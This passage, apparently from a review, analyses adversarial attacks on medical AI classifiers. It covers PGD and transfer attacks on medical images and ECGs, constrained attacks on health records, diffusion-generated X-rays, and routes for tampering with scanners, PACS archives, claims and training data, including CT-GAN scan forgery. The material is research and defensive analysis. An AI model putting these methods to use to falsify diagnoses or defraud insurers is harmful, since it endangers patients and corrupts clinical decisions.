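The black-box results in the table come from an easy case for an outside attacker, because the substitute model had the same architecture and pre-training as the target. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) pointed out that every earlier black-box study of medical images, including the one in the table, had also given the attacker the target's training data.

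They varied these conditions one at a time, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. Their budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the range from black to white. It was the largest budget at which the changes still looked subtle to them. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over PGD and its single-step version and over two network architectures:

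| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target with pre-training, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Substitute with pre-training, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Substitute with pre-training, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Substitute without pre-training, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **Target without pre-training, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
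| Substitute with same data and architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Substitute with other patients' data, same architecture | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Substitute with half as much of that data, different architecture | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On retinal images, the attack's effect ranges from complete reversal to a loss of 0.06, depending on what the attacker got right. Even the "other patients" came from the same public collection as the target's own. A real outsider would often have images from a different hospital and camera, and would probably do even worse.

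Wiedeman and Wang (2024) explain in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Pre-training on everyday photographs seems to make models more alike, because two networks with the same architecture start from identical parameters and both keep some of what they learned from the photographs. Bortsova and colleagues found that pre-training helped the attacker most on retinal images, where it also improved the target model's accuracy most. On lymph-node slides, where pre-training did not improve accuracy, attacks transferred better between networks without it.

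Developers face a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to transferred attacks, especially if they have little data. When a target model was trained on about 3,900 retinal images without pre-training, transferred attacks had almost no effect, but its AUROC was only 0.61 before any attack. Pre-training raised the AUROC to 0.88, and an attack transferred from a similar substitute model then reduced it to 0.13.

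Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not send test images to the target. An attacker who can do so can get around some of these obstacles by training the substitute on the target's outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on commercial image-recognition services in which the target misclassified more than 84% of the inputs made this way.

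### Heart tracings

PGD needs adapting for other kinds of data, because a change that is invisible in a photograph may be obvious elsewhere. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a smooth line. Ordinary PGD moves neighbouring points up and down independently, which leaves small square steps that no heart produces.

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020), Han, Hu and colleagues searched only for perturbations that would still work after smoothing. They ran PGD on the unblurred perturbation, but blurred it with bell-shaped weights of several widths before adding it to the tracing. Their target was a 13-layer network with 88% accuracy that had won a 2017 competition for classifying short single-lead recordings, like those from a smartwatch, as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise.

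The attack changed the network's answer for 74% of the test tracings that it had classified correctly. When the original showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the attack's target answer was "normal". Two medical specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings, and on average judged that both tracings belonged to the same class in all but 3.5 pairs (1.4%). They also tried to tell altered tracings from originals, and succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth version, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

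Those percentages are rough because there were only two readers, but adversarial inputs need this kind of check. If the specialists had also read the altered tracings differently, the network's new answers might have been correct. The attack was white-box. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find it hard to repeat the attack on data from a real device.

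### Pathology slides

The clearest evidence that the choice of network matters comes from digital pathology. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. They compared a ResNet, a convolutional network that passes small filters over the image, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate to one another. Without an attack, the two performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958.

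White-box PGD attacks reduced the ResNet's performance much more than the transformer's. At a perturbation budget of 0.00025, the ResNet's AUROC was 0.919 and the transformer's was 0.944. At 0.0015, they were 0.429 and 0.827. On a harder task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the 0.0015 budget reduced the ResNet's AUROC from 0.782 to zero. The transformer's advantage did not seem to come from its size or the amount of pre-training, because a larger convolutional network with more pre-training was about as vulnerable as the ResNet.

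Data from Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues show that an attacker needs a larger change to fool a transformer than a ResNet, but that the change can still go unnoticed. This is weaker than their conclusion that hospitals should prefer transformers because they are inherently robust. In a blinded test, observers began to notice the alterations at a budget of 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer, around a hundred times the largest budget in the main comparison. At a budget of 0.1, just below those thresholds, PGD succeeded on 64% of 450 image tiles against the ResNet and 61% against the transformer.

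### Records and questionnaires

Most random changes to the numbers and categories in a hospital record produce an impossible record, such as one where a patient's lowest heart rate of the day is higher than the highest. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) includes a test on intensive care records, which must satisfy 30 rules of this kind. The test starts from patients who died and whose deaths the model predicted correctly, and it counts any impossible record as a failed attack. An earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), found that an attacker must know how the fields relate to one another to produce any valid records.

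Some fields in a medical record are easier to exploit than others. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), a model that predicted death in hospital was most sensitive to the latest values for carbon dioxide in the blood, the protein albumin, and glucose. The paper suggests using this sensitivity to help doctors decide which tests to repeat before trusting a prediction.

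Liu attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask a person and then predicts whether they will die within four years. Liu changed the projection step so that, after each move, it returned the altered answers to values that were within the perturbation budget and satisfied 247 medical rules, for example that a pregnant patient is a woman aged between 15 and 50. On average across seven budgets, the weakest attack changed 33% of correct predictions and the strongest changed 65%.

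Those averages make the attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. The largest budget was 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which lets an attack change any answer to any other. Liu gives the example of changing a patient's age from 20 to 60, which a clinician would easily spot. At the smallest budget, 0.1, the attacks succeeded 18% to 37% of the time.

The idea of an adversarial record has a deeper problem. A doctor can look at an altered X-ray and confirm that it still shows the same lungs, but can't check an altered age or glucose value this way. If a form lists a younger patient as 60, a higher predicted risk of death is the right answer for the data given, and the problem is that the data are false. Large changes of this kind amount to lying on a form, which people could do long before machine learning. The attack adds a way to find which small false changes are enough to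 alter the prediction.

### Whether medical images are unusually easy to attack

Ma and colleagues argued that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. They tested three classifiers for the same diseases that Finlayson and colleagues had studied. White-box PGD with a maximum perturbation of 1/255 reduced the accuracy of all three to below 1%. They cited earlier work in which attacks on photographs often needed more than 8/255.

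They offered two explanations. Medical images are full of fine biological texture, so a network may respond to large areas unrelated to the disease. More importantly, in their view, networks designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object are too complex for a simple medical question. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose far more steeply for medical images than for photographs, so a small change to the image did more harm.

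However, the comparison of budgets is unfair. The figure for photographs refers to targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer out of many. Ma and colleagues needed only some wrong answer, and their main classifiers had only two possible answers. Their chest X-ray classifier was also weak even without an attack, with an AUROC of 0.61 despite an accuracy of 94%.

Bortsova and colleagues also reported that changes of the same size are easier to see on some types of image than on others. In their experiments, changes that were almost imperceptible on retinal images and slides were already visible on chest X-rays. In the black-box setting, the changes became visible before the attack reached its full strength. An attacker who needs only a tiny change on one type of image may therefore gain nothing if people can also see smaller changes on that type.

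In a larger study of chest X-rays, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) dispute that there is a single answer even for one type of image. Each of the 16 earlier papers they found on the subject used only one dataset, and nine tested only one architecture. They tested seven models on images from three public collections, with 18 possible findings per image.

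The ranking of the models depended on the measure of robustness. Under white-box PGD with a budget of 1/255, a model trained on NIH images did best when only the top-ranked finding counted. It was right 13.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on the CheXpert collection. When the top three findings counted, the NIH model came fourth out of six. Its accuracy on the top-ranked finding also depended on the source of the test images, rising from 13.8% to 34.4% on CheXpert images and falling to 3.3% on images from PadChest, a third collection.

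Ghamizi and colleagues also question whether every error should count equally. X-rays often show several diseases at once, radiologists disagree about them, and confusing two diseases is less harmful when they need the same treatment. They designed an attack that pushes the model toward findings that rarely occur with the true one. It was more effective than the ordinary attack and lowered the NIH model's figure from 13.8% to about 3%.

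A classifier that gets only 13.8% or even 34.4% of attacked images right is still useless, so the researchers are too generous to the models when they conclude that earlier claims of a 100% success rate are far from true. The results also suggest that the attacks could have been stronger. In one test, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget for changing the image grew, although every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The researchers suspect that 25 rounds were too few to search the larger space. Some models also did slightly worse against attacks built for another model than against attacks built on their own gradients, which should be stronger.

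The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, chest X-ray classifiers without special protection fail badly when the attacker has full access. Neither study shows that these classifiers fail more easily than a photograph classifier with the same number of possible answers would under the same type of attack.

### Attacks made with image generators

The attacks described so far that keep an image looking normal limit how much each pixel value can change. A newer approach lets an image generator redraw the whole image and relies on the generator to keep it realistic. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used Stable Diffusion, a generator that turns noise into an image guided by a text prompt.

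The method compresses the original X-ray, adds some noise, and has the generator remove the noise while following a short prompt about a chest X-ray, in which one word is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The classifier under attack then scores the rebuilt image, and the attacker uses the gradient to adjust how the system encodes the prompt, without changing the generator or the classifier. PGD, by contrast, changes the pixels directly.

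In a test for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the attack lowered the AUROC of three classifiers from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. With 15 possible findings, it lowered AUROCs from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49. Three older attacks lowered AUROC less in every case, and their images were less similar to the originals by standard measures.

The comparison with older attacks is somewhat doubtful because the version of PGD used here was probably far from full strength. It lowered the AUROC of one classifier, a ResNet, only from 0.756 to 0.745 in the atelectasis test, whereas Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues had both used PGD to drive ResNets' scores to zero. Most of the new attack's results are also close to 0.5, so it reduced the classifiers to roughly guessing and did not completely reverse their diagnoses, as PGD can. The baseline was the untouched original X-ray, so some of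 that loss may come from redrawing the image at all, whatever the prompt.

For the atelectasis images, a clinician's reading stayed the same after the attack in 95.9% of cases, so the classifiers had mostly changed their answers about X-rays that a doctor would still read the same way. For the images with many possible findings, the share was 73.8%. In the remaining quarter, the generator may have added or removed visible signs of disease, so a classifier's changed answer could have been correct. Pal and colleagues say their clinical evaluation is initial and needs more radiologists, and they have not yet tested whether an image made to fool one classifier also fools another.

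## Why a chosen change differs from a naturally occurring one

The retinal classifiers that Bortsova and colleagues attacked had an average AUROC of 0.94 on ordinary patient photographs and 0.00 on the same photographs after a search for the changes that would most worsen the classifiers' performance. Testing a classifier on ordinary photographs can therefore reveal very little about how it will perform on attacked ones, and vice versa.

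### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose that a model trained on patients from a distribution $P$ goes into use at a hospital whose patients come from a different distribution $Q$. How well it does there depends on its average loss under $Q$:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x), y)\big]$$

Each kind of patient counts in proportion to how often the hospital sees one. A study of attacks measures the largest loss within a set of allowed changes:

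$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

For each patient, the maximum is reached at the most harmful change $\delta$ within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The formula then averages over patients, so it is not a guarantee for any one of them, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Researchers can rarely compute the maximum exactly. PGD finds a harmful change, but perhaps not the most harmful one, so a model may be weaker than it appears in tests.

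A model can have a low average loss and still have a high worst-case loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, a simple linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, but 99% wrong when they moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction increased its loss. Ordinary digits almost never vary in that pattern, so it hardly affected the average loss.

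Robustness to chosen changes partly guarantees robustness to natural ones. If no change of 1/255 per pixel can fool a model, camera noise of that size cannot fool it either. But most ordinary shifts are not small by this measure. For example, the Boston hospital's new software left the old heart-rate item empty, a change that exceeds any small limit. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change because so many pixels take new values.

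A change in how common a disease is does not alter any individual input, but it can change a model's error rate. A model that calls everyone healthy is wrong 1% of the time at a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, and no attack on the inputs can make it do worse. At a hospital where 30% have the disease, the same model is wrong 30% of the time.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, similarly criticize tests that search within a fixed distance of the original input, because the altered inputs may not resemble anything a hospital would see. They would rather test for misspelled drug names and common scanner artifacts. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), about 31% came with no robustness tests.

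The weight given to ordinary and adversarial losses should depend on how often an attacker is present. If attackers supply a fraction $p$ of the inputs, the expected loss is roughly $(1-p)R_{\text{avg}} + pR_{\text{adv}}$, where $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average loss on ordinary inputs and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss on attacked ones. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a specially trained image classifier made more mistakes than a standard one on ordinary images and fewer on attacked ones. The specially trained classifier was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A screening clinic whose staff gain nothing from a wrong grade would have little reason to accept more mistakes on ordinary images in exchange for fewer on attacked ones, but an insurer might.

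In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose an intermediate measure that requires a model to withstand most of the changes within the budget instead of all of them. That seems reasonable for natural variation, but an attacker would look for the changes the model can't withstand.

### The gap in a linear model

A linear model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by a weight, adds the results, and classifies a mole as malignant if the total passes a threshold. Every weight has the same size $w$, but some are positive and some negative. Each number in the image may move up or down by $\epsilon$.

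An attacker who knows the weights raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one. Each change adds $w\epsilon$ to the score, so with $n$ inputs the score rises by $nw\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size in effect tosses a coin for each number. Its contributions mostly cancel, leaving an average effect of zero and a typical effect (the standard deviation) of $\sqrt{n}\,w\epsilon$. The ratio is

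$$\frac{n w \epsilon}{\sqrt{n}\, w \epsilon} = \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

The attack moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise typically does, although both change every pixel by the same amount. Noise has less than a one in a hundred trillion chance of moving the score in the attacker's direction by even 2% as much as the attack does.

In their 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues showed a photograph of a benign mole that a classifier had labelled benign with more than 99% confidence. After they added faint adversarial noise, the classifier labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence. They stressed that such noise has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance" and concluded that the attack does not show the model to be inaccurate in ordinary use.

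The calculation is right for noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, but many ordinary changes, such as a new scanner or a pen mark, alter many neighbouring pixels together. The calculation doesn't rule out such a change lining up with the weights by chance. The figure of 388 compares an attack with random noise, so it doesn't measure the gap between an attack and a new scanner.

The gap also depends on how many inputs the model has. A linear risk model with 91 inputs, as many as the Toronto mortality model, would have a ratio of at most 9.5. Unequal weights make the ratio smaller, because the effect of random noise is closer to that of a chosen change when only a few inputs matter. If the budget limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the square-root rule holds for any weights, as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial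 perturbations* (2015) reported for linear classifiers.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the rule to classifiers whose decision boundary curves only gently. They also found that if an attacker can search only $m$ random directions out of $n$, the smallest successful change is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as large as for an unrestricted attacker. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large, which may still be hard to see.

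Neural networks, which are not linear, show a similar gap between chosen and random changes. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested two standard photograph classifiers on images of the same size, 150,528 numbers each. Small chosen changes fooled them on 94% and 97% of the images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the smallest attack that had worked. At least one random change succeeded on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for the other.

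By the researchers' formula, those few successes would have been practically impossible if the boundary were perfectly flat, so either the real boundaries curve or the attack missed some smaller changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) supports the first explanation, since the networks it examined were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The linear example therefore gives a good estimate of the gap's size but is less useful for explaining its cause. Part of the cause may be what networks learn, such as non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a very small change.

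The gap between noise and attacks matters much less for borderline patients. In units of $w\epsilon$, the full attack moves the linear model's score by 150,528, and noise typically moves it by 388. A mole that scores 300 below the threshold will cross it through noise alone more than one time in five. A mole that scores 15,000 below will practically never do so, although an attacker could push it across with a tenth of the full perturbation. Sutton and colleagues prove a more general result, that the contrast between noise and attacks disappears if typical cases lie very close to the boundary. Finlayson and colleagues note that where doctors themselves cannot agree on a diagnosis, an attacker could consistently nudge the close calls, and a reviewer would have no easy way to object.

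### The case for treating them as one problem

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors in random noise come from the same weakness. The images a model gets wrong form a region in the space of possible images. Testing with noise estimates how often noisy copies of an image fall in that region, while an attacker searches for the point in it nearest the original image.

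If the boundary is flat, one of these determines the other. Add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in an image, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error lies 0.23 away. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the size Ford and colleagues use in their example, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away. For the 150,528 numbers of the medical images, it would lie about 38.8 away and the nearest error would still be at 0.23, some 167 times closer.

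This is compatible with the *Science* article's claim about chance. Noise of total size 0.23 would have to point almost exactly at the boundary to cause an error, so it practically never does. Noise 167 times larger crosses the boundary one time in a hundred.

The formula also shows why good results in noise give little protection. Cutting the error rate in the same noise from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48.

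Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks and found that most images came close to it. In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong answer, it found an error at 0.024. A formula fitted to one kind of mistake can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the nearest mistake of any kind.

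The theory assumes that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent from pixel to pixel, that the correct label stays the same, and that the boundary near the image is almost flat. Ford and colleagues also give a version that holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns the typical distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error, so it is less informative about a clean photograph.

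They also report exceptions. A digit classifier trained to resist small attacks was 78% accurate in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary one. Networks trained on noisy or attacked photographs did worse than ordinary networks in simulated fog and at low contrast. The theory applies even less to the usual clinical shifts, since a new billing code or a rarer disease is nothing like Gaussian noise. There is a good case that attacks and grainy images expose the same weakness, but the theory doesn't extend to distribution shift in general.

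In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with the idea that the amount of error is what matters for security. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between models. A one-step attack tries only one point near each image, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and usually finds an error there.

A broader argument for treating attacks and distribution shift as one problem comes from Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), written to accompany the *Science* article. Finlayson says that adversarial techniques help assess "worst-case performance against new data distributions". Formally, $R_{\text{adv}}$ equals the highest average loss under any distribution that someone could produce from $P$ by moving each image no further than the budget allows. In this formal sense an attack is a distribution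 shift, and Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list it as one of three kinds in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*.

But the set contains only distributions close to $P$, and the maximum ignores how likely each one is, so we can't use an attack to predict how much accuracy a model will lose at another hospital. An attack can still show that the model relies on something no doctor would, which is a good reason to distrust the model in a new setting.

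### What changes in practice

Unlike a hospital that replaces its scanner, an attacker chooses which patients the model will get wrong. The attacker may also have more freedom than the usual experiment allows. Gilmer and colleagues point out that real attackers can often choose the input they start from, and that some don't need to change it at all. In what they call a test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. This can work against any model that makes errors, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes it easier.

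Attackers may also respond when developers retrain a model, whereas scanners do not. If attackers choose a method without reference to the model, their inputs form a fixed distribution, and developers can collect examples and train on them much as they would after a change of equipment. If attackers see the new model before acting, they can adapt their inputs to it, so developers have no fixed distribution to train on.

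Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that will pay to remove a mole only if a classifier finds it suspicious. Fraudsters might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking whose moles they were, the fraudsters might switch to adversarial noise. Ordinary shift can also be a reaction to a model, as when radiologists come to rely on its marks, but they are not trying to get around it.

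The direction of the errors is a weaker clue to an attack. An attacker wants a particular mistake, such as the model calling a benign mole malignant, but ordinary shift can also push errors in one direction. For example, ink beside benign moles raised their malignancy ratings, and a risk score can overestimate risk for almost everyone. A run of errors in one direction is therefore evidence of an attack only if somebody stood to gain from it.

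The number of patients affected usually differs as well. A software change affects every patient whose data pass through the new system, whereas an attack affects only the inputs the attacker controls, which may come from one patient, or from thousands if the attacker is a large billing department. In theory, attacks can take little effort to repeat. Sutton and colleagues prove for a simple model with many inputs that a change which pushes one case well past the decision boundary will very probably do the same to other cases in its class.

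Small attacks are hard to see in population statistics. If a clinic sends 10,000 photographs a month and about 10% come back positive, the number of positives will vary by about 30 from month to month through chance alone. Five false positives from an attacker would not stand out. The Boston software change was easier to see because it emptied whole columns of data. An attack on thousands of claims might be just as visible, particularly if all of them used the same trick.

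### Where an attack begins

Much of the work on images defines an adversarial input as one made by slightly changing an input that the model had handled correctly. Gilmer and colleagues instead define it by intent, as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. For them, what matters is "that an adversary supplied it, not that the example itself is somehow special".

A computer can check whether a change fits a definition of attacks based on form, but such a definition can include accidents. Ford and colleagues tested a network on very noisy photographs and found it 57% accurate. It was 10% accurate on a public version of the same test, whose images had gone through ordinary JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had intended the compression to reduce the network's accuracy.

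The definition by form also leaves out much of what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which attackers would have to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Finlayson and colleagues' example of the mole and the insurer comes close, but the auditor has never seen the original photograph, so the fraudster only needs a picture that looks like a real mole on the right patient.

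A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, and rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose one doctor happens to photograph a mole at such an angle, while another tries several angles and submits the image that gets the operation approved. The two files could be identical, but if an attack is defined by intent, only the second doctor has attacked the model. Finlayson and colleagues call even the second doctor's conduct an ethical gray zone.

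Another doctor takes several ordinary photographs of a mole and sends the one with the highest malignancy score. If a classifier wrongly calls 5% of photographs of benign moles malignant, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40% with ten photographs and 64% with twenty. Errors on photographs of the same mole tend to occur together, so the true chances are probably lower. Still, choosing among natural images moves the error rate from the average toward the worst case.

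Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use a similar procedure as a test. They score each classifier on the frame it handles worst in a run of video frames that look alike to people. They class this as a natural shift because nobody has altered the frames. Under the definition used here, it would be an attack if somebody picked the frame to mislead the model.

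Intent also matters. A nurse who retakes a blurred photograph because the software rejected it is responding to the model, as an attacker does, but wants its output to be correct.

The last case concerns insurance billing. Finlayson and colleagues report that the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay, and to use codes for the diseases that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the resulting claim can be true. But if a doctor leaves out another true code because an algorithm would reject it, the claim is an adversarial input in the broad sense that somebody chose it to change a model's output.

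Under Gilmer and colleagues' narrower wording, whether this counts as an attack depends on whether the approval is a mistake. If the patient was entitled to the treatment, the doctor has kept the model from making an error. The same problem arises with another of Finlayson and colleagues' examples, in which a doctor adds certain phrases to a record so that an algorithm will approve opioids for a patient who badly needs them. The broad definition applies regardless of who is right about the treatment, but it puts this doctor in the same category as a fraudster. Calling something an attack in this broad sense therefore doesn't imply that it was wrong.

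Defining an attack by intent limits what software can detect. If an attack can be the same file as a photograph chosen in good faith, no program that reads only the file can reliably tell them apart. An investigator would need to know how many photographs the clinic took, which ones it discarded, and whether anyone saw the model's scores before choosing.

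## Where an attacker can reach images, records and training data

A technician runs the CT scanner from a workstation, which sends the images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Radiologists and models retrieve the images from the PACS. The radiologist's report goes into the patient's record, which staff use to assign billing codes for the insurer. A developer may later use the scan and the report to train a new model.

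Two threat analyses cover much of this access. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) mapped the computers that handle scans, and *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) listed the staff who could tamper with training data. The second paper's attack scenarios are hypothetical, and it documents no real incident.

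| Point on the route | Who can reach it | What they must know about the model | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner | Technicians, clinicians, sometimes patients | Very little, if they can see its output | A genuine image, and perhaps some discarded ones |
| Archive and network | IT staff, suppliers' engineers, intruders | Nothing to forge a disease; the model or a good substitute to fool only the model | Login records, or a mismatch with an earlier copy |
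| Typed record | Clinical and clerical staff | Which fields matter | An entry under a user's name |
| Insurance claim | Doctors and billing staff | Which codes the insurer accepts | The claim, which the insurer can compare with the record |
| Training data | Staff at contributing hospitals, labellers, anyone who publishes text online | Roughly what the model will learn to do | The altered examples, if developers keep them |
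| Supplied model | The vendor's staff and contractors, anyone who shares models online | Usually everything | Changed parameters, which are hard to interpret |

### At the camera or scanner

A person taking the photographs can influence the result by choosing the angle or which photograph to send, as in the earlier mole example. PGD is much harder to use here because it needs an image file.

Ordinary shift enters at the same point, through new equipment and different settings, and is hard to remove afterwards. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* describes a study that used an advanced process to make images from different scanners more alike. Models could still easily identify where the scans came from.

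A hospital that monitors only the model's output may not be able to distinguish a clinic with a new camera from one that has begun selecting photographs to get positive results, because either may suddenly send more images that test positive. The hospital could check whether the increase began after the clinic bought a new camera, and whether the extra positives are mostly in patients whose positive result benefits someone.

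### In the archive and on the hospital network

An attacker can edit an image once it is a file. An intruder who controls the PACS server can reach every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can reach only some. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers that were visible from the internet. Most hospitals' archives also connect to an internal network that many departments use.

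With one hospital's permission, the researchers tested its radiology department. They entered at night when cleaners opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. The computer intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's system had sent unencrypted. Within ten minutes the researchers also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice". *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing by the US health department (HHS), covered the study that July. The test shows that such access was possible at one hospital some years ago, so it is weak evidence about how exposed hospitals are now.

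A software update to the archive can also change files, for example by compressing them more heavily. The update would alter every image in much the same way, so comparing a few archived scans with the scanner's own copies should reveal the change. One tampered scan among thousands would probably escape such a spot check. If staff noticed it, they might mistake it for a damaged file.

### Forging a scan that also fools a doctor

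An attacker who can edit scans can either add a faint perturbation or forge signs of disease. The perturbation fools only the model, and a radiologist who opens the scan can overrule the model. Forging signs of disease takes no knowledge of any model and misleads the radiologist too.

Mirsky and colleagues forged lung scans using generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, so both improve. Their program cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks the centre and has the first network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm wide, adds fake cancers. The other, trained on benign nodules under 3 mm wide, replaces a tumour with harmless-looking tissue. The program then adds noise to hide the blurring and pastes the cube back.

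Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that some were fake. The researchers gave the same scans to a lung-cancer model that had won a major competition in 2017. The table counts the readings that found cancer:

| Scans | Radiologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 genuine, healthy | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
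| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 9 of 90 | 4 of 30 |

The attack's success rates from these counts are slightly lower than those in the paper's introduction, which says that the model misdiagnosed every tampered patient and the radiologists called 94% of the patients with removed cancers healthy. The counts show that the radiologists did so in 90% of readings.

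The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones, and they suspected some genuine scans. With so few scans, these percentages are rough. The quality of the forgery clearly mattered. When a simpler program pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

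The model in the study mostly gave the right answer for the picture it received, although the study is often described as an attack on AI. A perfect model would have made the same mistakes about the patients, so making models resistant to small perturbations would not help. Having a doctor check the model's answer would not help either, though it is a useful safeguard against perturbations that affect only the model. A second scan or a biopsy could expose the forgery. The radiologists thought that all the added cancers needed follow-up and that a third of them needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. If the follow-up found healthy lungs, the hospital would probably first suspect that it had accidentally mixed up two patients' scans, which would have the same result.

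### Typed records and claims

An attacker can put false information in a medical record without breaking into a hospital, because staff type entries as part of their jobs and much of what they type comes from patients. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, so that false histories accumulate in the data used to train future models. They estimate this would cost up to $200,000 but have low confidence in the scenario because it has no precedent.

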